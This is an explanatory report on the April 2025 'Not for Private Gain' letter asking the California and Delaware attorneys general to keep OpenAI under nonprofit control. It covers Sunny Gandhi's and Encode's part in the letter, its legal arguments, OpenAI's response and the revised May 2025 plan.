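# Sunny Gandhi, Encode and the Not For Private Gain letter on OpenAI's restructuring

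## OpenAI's restructuring plan and Sunny Gandhi's part in the letter against it

Not for Private Gain (2025) is an open letter against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the control of the charity that founded it. Thirty-five people and two organisations signed it, including three Nobel laureates and ten former OpenAI employees. They sent it on 17 April 2025 to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and made it public on 23 April. The second signatory listed is Sunny Gandhi, then vice president of political affairs at Encode, a small advocacy group that works on AI policy.

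The signatories asked the attorneys general to put thirteen questions to OpenAI, including what had changed since May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the company's unusual structure kept it to its mission. They also asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and leave the nonprofit in charge, with a board independent and well staffed enough to stand up to management.

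Press reports differ slightly on when the group sent the letter. The Associated Press and Jones (2025), in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI’s nonprofit structure change*, reported that the group sent it in the week of publication. The group's May 2025 follow-up, Not for Private Gain (2025), gives 17 April, which fits the "last Thursday" in *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, published by Obsolete, a newsletter that had obtained the letter. OpenAI's board received its copy the evening before publication, according to NBC DFW.

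### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company, and the founders did not want the most powerful AI to be built first by a business that answered to shareholders. Altman wrote in an email to Musk that year that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit.

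The technology they had in mind was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's founding documents give the charity's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", rather than to build AGI. They also rule out "the private gain of any person", the phrase behind the letter's title. Donors gave $130.5 million on those terms.

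That was not nearly enough. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. They therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and surrounded it with restrictions:

- The nonprofit wholly owned a managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct the business itself, where an ordinary controlling shareholder mostly just elects directors.
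- The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Every investor and employee was subject to it.
- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.
- AGI, if OpenAI ever built it, would belong to the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, a key investor, had rights to OpenAI's other technology but not to AGI.
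- Investors' returns had a ceiling, with everything above it going to the nonprofit.

OpenAI also had a Charter, a public statement of principles in which it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

The ceiling on returns, or profit cap, is easiest to see with numbers.

In an example with invented figures, a fund invests $1 billion under a 100-fold cap, so it can take out at most $100 billion. If its share of the profits would be $150 billion without the cap, the fund keeps $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $50 billion. If its share would be $80 billion, the fund keeps all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing from the cap.

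The 100-fold figure comes from a statement by Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed the letter, quoted by Obsolete. OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its caps by November 2025, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), so outsiders can't calculate what they were worth. A cap that high would have no effect in most scenarios. It was meant for the case where OpenAI builds AGI and earns what the company in 2019 called "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors. The nonprofit's direct share in the business was about 2 per cent, according to press reports from 2023. It mainly held control of the business and a claim on any value above the caps.

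### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of company available under Delaware law. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. But they do not have to put that benefit first, as a charity's directors must.

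Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. The plan would also have left the nonprofit with no more say over the business than any minority shareholder.

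In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention the profit caps, although journalists had reported that investors were making their money conditional on removing them. It also did not say who would own AGI or whether the new company would keep the promises in the Charter.

OpenAI's stated reasons were mostly financial. Unlike its competitors, it could not offer investors and staff ordinary shares. By the spring of 2025 it also faced a deadline. It had agreed a 40-billion-dollar funding round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of 300 billion dollars, and NBC DFW reported that the round could shrink by as much as 10 billion dollars if the restructuring was not complete by 31 December. More money may have been at risk, since Obsolete counted more than 46 billion dollars raised since October 2024, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if OpenAI missed various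 deadlines.

### Why two state attorneys general could stop it

A charity has no owners, so no shareholder can sue its directors if they neglect its purpose. The people it exists to benefit are usually too many and too scattered to sue, so American states give that job to the attorney general. OpenAI exists to benefit everyone, on a plain reading of its founding documents.

Jennings had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Bonta had it because the organisation operates from San Francisco and keeps its charitable assets in California. The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose, and that the attorney general is responsible for protecting the beneficiaries. A California statute gives that state's attorney general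 primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts.

OpenAI therefore needed the approval of both offices, as *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) explained in *Fortune*, or more precisely an undertaking from each attorney general not to object. It obtained both undertakings in October 2025 in return for a list of conditions.

Both offices were already looking at the matter when the letter arrived. Jennings had said the previous autumn that her office would review any such transaction. Bonta's staff had asked OpenAI for information late in 2024, but would not confirm to the Associated Press that there was an investigation. The same week the letter was sent, Bonta's office also turned down a request from Musk, who was suing OpenAI over the restructuring, to sue in the name of the State of California. The office said that Musk, as the owner of the rival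 xAI, seemed to have a personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets. The refusal left any enforcement on California's behalf to Bonta, which made it a good time for a petition from people with no stake in a competitor.

### Encode and its earlier court brief

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, when she was 15, as a network of unpaid students called Encode Justice. Qureshi (2026), a write-up of a long interview, reports that Revanur found it hard to turn volunteers' energy into results and moved the group towards professional lobbying and coalitions of people who already had a stake in AI policy: bereaved parents, religious conservatives, actors worried about voice cloning, and AI safety researchers.

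Encode has remained small, with ten people listed on its staff page in July 2026. The only Encode funder named in coverage of the letter is the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Obsolete disclosed the grant because its reporter held a residency there.

Encode had opposed the restructuring in court four months before the letter. On 29 December 2024, two days after OpenAI published its plan, Encode (2024) announced that it had filed an amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's federal lawsuit in Oakland. (An amicus, or "friend of the court", offers the judge an argument without being a party to the case.) The full title of Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) limits its support to "the part" of Musk's request that sought to block the restructuring.

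Two people connected with that filing were also involved with the letter in April. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, had publicly supported the filing, and one of the lawyers who filed it for Encode was Tyler Whitmer, whom Obsolete later named as an author of the letter. So the letter grew at least partly out of an existing collaboration, which also brought Encode subpoenas from OpenAI later in 2025.

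### What is known about Gandhi

Gandhi's background is in computer science and political campaigning. He studied computer science at Indiana University, did technical work at NASA, the consultancy Deloitte and a nuclear energy company, and interned with the law firm Mayer Brown. His published research includes work on a benchmark of legal reasoning in language models.

By November 2024 Gandhi was vice president of political affairs, according to Encode Justice's *Sunny Gandhi*. His best-known work from that period was on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test advanced AI systems and protected whistleblowers. He led Encode's co-sponsorship of the bill, according to the Federalist Society's *Sunny Gandhi*, a speaker's page on the site of a conservative legal association. Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The same page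 says Gandhi spearheaded the efforts that led to the first US law on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. Both claims about his role probably come from his own side, since the Federalist Society notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies.

His title varies between sources. The newsletter Obsolete called him Encode's "political director" in April 2025, but this was probably shorthand, since Encode's staff biography, *Sunny Gandhi*, still listed him as vice president of political affairs in October 2025. The letter gives only his affiliation, "Encode AI". By the summer of 2026 he was co-executive director with Adam Billen.

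The newer version of Encode's *Sunny Gandhi*, online in August 2026, gives the most direct statement about his part in the OpenAI campaign. It says he "helped lead Encode's campaign to preserve nonprofit governance and control in OpenAI's restructuring". His employer wrote this more than a year after the letter, and "helped lead" could describe many kinds of work, but the claim is consistent with the reporting from April 2025. His other biographies, including his entry on Encode's staff page a month earlier, do not mention OpenAI. That staff page lists the OpenAI work under a colleague's name.

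### Who wrote the letter

That colleague is Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and the accounts of authorship differ over him.

Obsolete reported that the letter's primary authors were Page Hedley, Gandhi and Whitmer. Hedley is a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018 and had recently left Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he worked on AI policy. Whitmer had by then founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Calvin is not among the three, but Encode (2025) described him as "a lead author of Not For Private Gain" when it publicised a further open letter to OpenAI that August. *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, a podcast episode from the legal publication *Lawfare* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), describes Hedley as a "co-author".

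These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile using the signature list. It groups the names into academics, AI researchers, former employees and civil society, in that order. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and Whitmer are listed, in that order, before all the groups, though Hedley would otherwise belong with the former employees. These four probably organised the letter, and Obsolete's reporter either left one of them out or heard that Calvin had done less of the writing. The reporter evidently had good access, and also had ties to the people involved through past consulting work for Longview and the Omidyar residency. Neither tie gives the reporter an obvious reason to inflate Gandhi's role.

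No public source shows who drafted which part of the letter. Given their jobs, Calvin may have handled the law and Gandhi the politics of building a coalition, but that is a guess, and none of the letter's particular arguments can safely be attributed to Gandhi.

Gandhi is not named in the record of the campaign after April. Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Vivian Dong of Whitmer's organisation and the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff signed the follow-up letter of May 2025, and the first four signed the assessment of the finished restructuring that November. In September 2026 the group reviewed OpenAI's compliance in Not for Private Gain (2026), which Calvin and Brian McGrail, Encode's senior policy counsel, signed for Encode. These documents were more technical and had fewer signatories, and Encode had a lawyer sign each time, so Gandhi's absence is weak evidence about what he was doing out of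 public view. The only documentation of his part in the campaign is the April letter and one sentence in a biography.

Hedley was the public face of the letter and gave interviews to the Associated Press, Semafor and *Lawfare*. Arguing for keeping the structure, Hedley told Jones that "if there are inefficiencies, you can fix them", but that if investors dislike the mission coming first, "that's too bad". None of the reports on the letter by Obsolete, the Associated Press, *Fortune*, NBC DFW and Semafor quotes Gandhi.

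### The other signatories

Eleven academics in law, business and economics signed alongside the four organisers. Two of them, Oliver Hart of Harvard and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia, are Nobel laureates in economics. Hart won for work on contract theory, and Stiglitz is a former chief economist of the World Bank. Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School also signed, as did Katharina Pistor and Anu Bradford of Columbia. Because the letter was about directors' duties and the control of companies, the academics were probably the signatories who carried the most weight with a state legal office.

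Three AI researchers signed the letter: Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the third laureate among the signatories.

Ten of the signatories, including Hedley, are former OpenAI employees. Goldman counted nine, evidently leaving Hedley out. The other nine are Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. Earlier that month, five of them (Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry) had joined an amicus brief that twelve former employees filed in Musk's lawsuit, with Lessig as their lawyer. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit while others were "understandably cynical" because Musk runs a competitor.

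Most of the remaining signatories come from civil society. The Center for Humane Technology and the Tech Oversight Project signed as organisations. The eight individuals include Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook manager, Joan Neal of the Catholic lobby group NETWORK, and Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance.

Some published lists of the letter's signatories are wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) named the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda, Ramana Kumar and four anonymous current OpenAI employees as signatories, but none of them signed. The outlet seems to have confused the letter with the "Right to Warn" appeal, a June 2024 open letter on protections for AI whistleblowers that matches those details. Any list that includes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman is also wrong, because he died in March 2024, nine months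 before OpenAI published the plan.

Several signatories put out their own statements, which show that they had reached the same conclusion from different starting points. Hinton said he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to "execute that mission instead of enriching their investors". He added that he was glad there was an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

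Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. In a statement that NBC DFW printed, he said that throughout those years the leadership told staff that the company's primary duty was to humanity, and "claimed this was a legally binding promise".

Zingales disputed the financial case for the restructuring, arguing that a cap of 100 times the money invested "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise funds. He concluded that the purpose of moving control to a for-profit company had to be to override the mandate that AI should benefit humanity. OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars in the preceding months with the caps still in place, which gives his argument some support. But investors provided a good part of that money on the understanding that the structure would change, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of what they would have invested under permanent caps.

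## The letter's case for keeping nonprofit control

The letter is mainly an argument about charity law. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and control of a company that may build AGI is the best tool it has for that. On this view, the nonprofit's directors can't give up control for any amount of money, and OpenAI's difficulties in raising capital don't change that. The signatories mostly quote OpenAI on how dangerous AI might be and say little of their own, so the attorneys general could accept the argument without taking a side on the danger.

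### What the charity is for

Not for Private Gain bases its argument on the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, and the letter considers it legally subordinate to the purpose itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI also promised in its Charter to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. So a plan could make OpenAI more likely to build AGI first and still violate the charity's purpose.

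OpenAI puts more weight on building AGI than this suggests. When it announced its plan, OpenAI (2024) said that since 2019 it had meant to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". But that still makes building AGI a means of achieving the mission, so the signatories' reading of the articles is well supported.

The letter is full of quotations from OpenAI's leaders. They are embarrassing for the company, but they also have a legal use. In California, "oral and informal declarations" can be evidence of a charity's purpose alongside its founding documents, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*. Delaware courts consider such evidence only if the articles are ambiguous. The most useful quotations are these:

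- Altman said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".
- In 2019 someone asked Brockman online why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. He answered that "we needed to custom-write rules", and gave as examples a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.
- Altman said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that people could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it. (The letter dates this to 2020, but its own footnote gives May 2019.)
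- In 2021 Altman said OpenAI's leaders had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit, where more is always better".

Brockman's answer is probably the most damaging, although the signatories put it in a footnote. It shows that OpenAI's president thought a PBC's standard rules were not enough, five years before OpenAI proposed to become one.

### The six safeguards

The signatories took most of their list of safeguards from Altman's testimony to Congress in May 2023, and added the stop-and-assist commitment from the Charter. They then compared the existing structure with the December 2024 plan:

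| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| 2. Leaders have a fiduciary duty to advance the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| 3. Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no |
| 4. OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown |
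| 5. AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for the benefit of humanity | Yes | No by default |
| 6. OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

"Rumored no" refers to the press reports about investors' conditions. The board entry is "Unknown" because OpenAI had not said who would sit on the new company's board. Reports also conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares, and he denied a rumour that he would get 7 per cent.

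"No by default" means that AGI would presumably belong to the new company and its investors unless OpenAI arranged otherwise. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit could subsidise access to AGI or hand control of it to a government. The signatories pointed out that a PBC could adopt the stop-and-assist promise and later drop it for commercial reasons.

### How the directors' duties would change

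The first two rows matter most, because they decide whether anyone could make OpenAI put its mission first.

Suppose OpenAI has a very profitable model ready, but its safety staff think releasing it would put the public at serious risk. A charity's directors have to hold the model back if the mission requires it, even if OpenAI never makes a profit as a result. If they release it anyway, the attorneys general can sue them. A PBC's directors have to weigh the danger to the public against the shareholders' returns. They might well hold the model back too, but no attorney general could sue them for striking the wrong balance.

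The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter largely bears this out. Besides shareholders' returns and the stated public benefit, a PBC's directors must weigh the interests of people whom the company materially affects. They owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from that public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the company can sue over the balance. At OpenAI's valuation of $300 billion, that would have meant about $6 billion of shares. (If the company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares would be enough.)

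The signatories concluded that only investors with strong reasons to push the company towards profit would be able to sue. This overstates the danger somewhat. The nonprofit would also have been a shareholder, and with 2 per cent it could have sued to defend the mission. The statute also protects directors from suits by investors by upholding an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

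*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a case in which a Delaware court applied that rule in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price. The court dismissed the suit and held that a PBC's directors have no duty to seek the highest value for shareholders at the expense of everything else, even when control changes hands.

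So the letter's closing claim that the new company would have "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns" is wrong. The body of the letter is more careful, and refers to a duty to consider those returns. But the ruling does little to weaken the main point, because directors who may give up some profit for the mission may also do the reverse, and OpenAI's plan would have replaced an obligation to the mission with that discretion. In its follow-up of May 2025, Not for Private Gain added that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's mission.

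### Why no price would be enough

According to Obsolete, the letter's most distinctive argument was that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. Other critics at the time mostly wanted the nonprofit to get a better price.

The signatories quoted the California Supreme Court's decision in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), in which three trustees sued to stop what they saw as a breach of their college's charitable trust. Under *Holt*, a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would benefit the public. The charitable work that OpenAI proposed for the nonprofit, however good, is not the same as making sure that AGI goes well.

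The letter illustrates this with an imaginary charity whose mission is to keep nuclear technology safe and which controls the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1943 the charity sells control to a company so that the charity can pursue other good causes. The charity would then be rich, but would have lost its influence over nuclear technology just when that influence mattered most.

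The signatories also doubted that the nonprofit would get anything for giving up control, since the shares would only replace its existing economic interest. If that interest were worth a hypothetical $30 billion and the nonprofit received $30 billion of shares, it would have given up control for nothing in return. The nonprofit also did not need the deal to do charitable work, since it had already made grants of more than $10 million in the 2020 fiscal year and about $2.6 million in 2023.

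"No price" is still too strong as a general claim. Obsolete's reporter suggested the counterexample of a fully independent nonprofit with $150 billion that lobbied for binding safeguards on advanced AI. OpenAI is one of several leading companies, and if it slows down for safety, another may overtake it. A charity that changed the rules for all of them might do more for the mission than one that controlled OpenAI. The Manhattan Project analogy is also weakest here, because it leaves out competitors.

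The signatories answer in a single sentence that money can in principle buy influence over AI, but could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They offer no evidence for this, though it is plausible. OpenAI had not proposed a lobbying charity of this kind, so the argument still holds against the plan it announced.

### What *Oberly v. Kirby* supports

The letter's main legal authority is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court case that began as a family quarrel over a charitable foundation. Fred Kirby, who controlled the foundation, had secretly made his wife and children members, and they later removed his siblings from the board. Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit and also challenged the foundation's swap of its shares in Alleghany, a company Kirby chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned.

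The judges reasoned from the special duty of those who control a charity that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. In a footnote, they added that approval by independent directors does not make such an action binding. Otherwise, OpenAI might have protected the restructuring by leaving the vote to directors with no financial stake in it.

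However, the attorney general lost the case. The court found the share swap fair and upheld the dismissal of every claim. Just before the passage that the signatories quote, it warned that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of "facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors. It also put the burden of proof on the attorney general when independent directors have approved a deal. Jennings would therefore have needed to prove a clear threat to OpenAI's purpose, not just that keeping control was wiser. The signatories do not mention the outcome of the case or these limits on the attorney general.

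OpenAI's case was more favourable to the letter's signatories than the Kirby case. The Kirby foundation held investments and gave away the profits, so swapping one portfolio for another did not affect its purpose, but OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up the business through which it pursued its purpose.

The letter cites a closer comparison in a footnote. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate company Hershey. According to the letter, the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. But a Pennsylvania ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California.

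### Competition and investors

The signatories accepted that OpenAI's main public reason for restructuring, its disadvantage against competitors that can offer ordinary shares, might be relevant. But they argued that OpenAI had chosen a structure that would put it at some disadvantage, and that its charity has no duty to win market share. Getting ahead serves the mission only if the public is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a competitor.

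They gave several reasons to doubt that, most of them from press reports:

- OpenAI had reportedly made its safety testing less thorough, with too little time and too few resources.
- It had rushed safety tests to meet a product's release date.
- It had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to the team responsible for making AGI safe, and had broken the promise.
- It had supported AI regulation in public and lobbied against it in private.
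- Altman had said that limiting the world's supply of computing power might soon become important. He was meanwhile trying to arrange trillions of dollars of new computing infrastructure, with what the letter calls "U.S. adversaries".
- OpenAI had coerced departing employees into very restrictive agreements not to criticise it.

The signatories concluded that OpenAI's best claim to be the right company to build AGI was its duty to the public, which the restructuring would remove. The argument is less conclusive than it looks because it depends on comparing OpenAI with its competitors, and the signatories said nothing about how those competitors behaved. Instead, they asked OpenAI whether it thought other leading companies would put humanity at risk.

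They also expected OpenAI to argue that an American company must build AGI before a Chinese one. They answered that OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the US government. They added that a company driven by profit might even work against American security, and pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia's lobbying for looser export controls. The proposed transfer fits the Charter, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI's management or investors agreeing to it.

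The signatories conceded in a footnote that a commercial company could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. But they objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, had repeatedly benefited from being a charity, and now wanted to abandon that structure under the kind of pressure it was supposed to resist. This case is narrower and easier to defend than a claim that every public benefit corporation is unsafe.

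OpenAI told the court in Musk's lawsuit that investors wanted a simpler capital structure and found its profit caps unfamiliar. The signatories argued that this might be a reason to change the caps, but it did not explain why the nonprofit had to lose control. OpenAI's only public argument about control was that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever this helped the mission, but could not put those interests ahead of the mission.

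This is a good answer to what OpenAI had said in public. OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 kept a form of nonprofit control and dropped the caps, which also suggests that the two were separable. But investors may have objected to control as well. Obsolete later reported that they balked at it after the board briefly fired Altman in 2023. The signatories also wanted to keep the caps, so they offered investors no simpler structure. The signatories never estimated how much money OpenAI might lose if it met their demands.

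### What the signatories asked for

Four of the letter's thirteen questions concern the board's reasons for the plan, two concern directors' conflicts of interest, and seven concern the terms. The signatories asked whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, whether any director would receive shares, and who could act if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity. They also asked for OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the caps, and whether Microsoft would gain rights to AGI.

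The signatories then asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and preserve the safeguards. They accepted that AGI could belong to "a similar entity" instead of the nonprofit, as long as that entity's sole responsibility was to benefit humanity. They also wanted directors and people with a special interest, as well as the attorneys general, to be able to enforce the mission.

Since the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, the signatories asked for a stronger board as well:

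- A majority of directors should have no personal interest in the business.
- The board should have enough expertise, staff and money to oversee a company with thousands of employees.
- Management should report regularly on anything that might conflict with the mission, and answer directors' questions promptly.
- The attorneys general, or an independent body that they appoint, should oversee the changes.
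- Any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring should go.

*Oberly v. Kirby* gives the last request some support. The Supreme Court of Delaware wrote in a footnote that courts have "the power and the duty to remove a faithless fiduciary" from a charity. The attorneys general would therefore have had to persuade a judge.

### Undisclosed terms and the board's record

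OpenAI had published so little about its plan that the signatories had to rely on press reports and legal defaults for much of the comparison. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the two plain "No" entries follow from the published plan and the Delaware statute. For the rest, the signatories marked what they did not know and asked OpenAI about it. They were also right about the caps, which OpenAI confirmed in May it would drop.

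The "Yes" entries have a similar weakness. The agreement that governed OpenAI's for-profit business was not public, so the signatories relied largely on OpenAI's own descriptions of the existing structure.

A more serious objection is that the nonprofit's board might not use its control well. Everything on the list of OpenAI's broken promises happened while the nonprofit was in charge. The signatories replied in a footnote that a breach of duty calls for enforcing the duty, and their demands for a stronger board also address the objection. But they did not discuss the best-known case of the board using its power against management. The board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman in 2023, yet he was back within days.

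They could still reply that replacing a weak board is easier than restoring a lost duty. That is probably right, but it depends on attorneys general who are willing and able to act. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, doubts that they are. He argues in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025) that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or political will to hold companies to account, and he would prefer a federal charter for the leading AI companies. Delaware's attorney general raised a similar worry in *Oberly v. Kirby*. He told the court that it was unfair to make a charity's beneficiaries rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official", but the judges replied that Delaware law gives that job to the attorney general.

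## OpenAI's defence and the views of other critics

OpenAI argued that its mission had become too expensive to pursue without ordinary investors. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it dropped the profit caps and did not promise that the new company's directors would have to put the mission first. Not For Private Gain kept pressing for that promise. Some other critics wanted the charity to get a better price, some wanted a different charity, and Musk wanted the business itself.

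### OpenAI's case for restructuring

In its December 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies had added at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. But in 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, and the cash donations would have covered less than 2 per cent of that. In May 2025 Altman told staff that making OpenAI's services available to everyone required "hundreds of billions of dollars" and might eventually require trillions.

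Investors had accepted capped returns in 2019, when Microsoft put in $1 billion. OpenAI said that investors now needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" because it was raising more money. Altman pointed out that Anthropic and xAI, two of OpenAI's main competitors, were already public benefit corporations.

Investors who joined the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). OpenAI's lawyers later told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure. Obsolete saw this as contradicting press reports that the October round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even if some investors decline.

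OpenAI's best argument was that raising this money itself served the mission. More than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week by late 2024, most of them for free, and Altman said the company had to limit their usage because it couldn't supply enough computing power. If giving people useful AI benefits humanity, a better-funded OpenAI can do more of it. This is a substantive reply to the signatories' point that a charity has no duty to win market share, but it is weaker in the situation they worried about most, where serving the mission means holding a product back. OpenAI's need for capital also doesn't explain why its directors had to stop putting the mission first.

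OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would be better off, because the existing structure did not let it "easily do more than control the for-profit", whereas shares would give it money for charitable work. In September 2025, OpenAI's chair put the planned stake at more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*), over 700 times what donors had given in cash. The signatories had objected that shares would only replace an interest the nonprofit already owned. But shares are much easier to sell than a claim on profits above a cap, so the exchange would at least have made it easier to fund grants.

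### The revised plan of 5 May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, which would be a large shareholder. Bret Taylor said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

In a call with reporters, Taylor added that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the same as its own at first. He would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be, Fortune (2025) reported.

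The restructuring would remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that they "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. This is a weak reason, because if competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors will never reach the caps and so will lose nothing to them. Altman's other reason, that investors would find a normal structure easier to understand, is more convincing.

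Taylor called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, and Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company. SoftBank's finance chief went further, saying on an earnings call that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed". Critics took the remark as a sign that the nonprofit's control would be cosmetic. But SoftBank stood to get ordinary, uncapped shares under either plan, so it could have been content even if the nonprofit's control was real.

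### The follow-up letter of 12 May

A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". It welcomed OpenAI's decision to leave the nonprofit's charitable purpose unchanged, but argued, for three reasons, that the plan still failed to protect the mission.

They mainly objected that a PBC's directors would still only have to balance the mission against profit. Letting the nonprofit choose the directors does not change their legal duties.

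If the PBC's directors decided to release a profitable model that the nonprofit considered unsafe, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would face the same decision under the same law. The authors thought the replacements might have to make the same choice, even if they expected to lose their seats for it. This goes too far, since Delaware gives a PBC's directors a lot of discretion, and the nonprofit could appoint people who would hold the model back, though nothing would oblige those directors to do so.

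The authors also expected the nonprofit to lose much of its control, because it would become a shareholder instead of managing the business. They quoted a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that a majority of votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". At that point, according to press reports, OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors.

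Weakening the nonprofit's control would also weaken enforcement, because the attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit's board. If the nonprofit cannot make the company put safety first, the attorneys general can't either.

The authors then proposed a version of the plan that would meet more of their concerns:

- OpenAI should state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. Shareholders' interests would come second.
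- It should also make that duty enforceable. One way was to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the old operating agreement, including the power to fire directors and executives, and to protect those powers from later amendment.
- The alternative was a separate system of enforcement, at least as independent and strong as the attorneys general.

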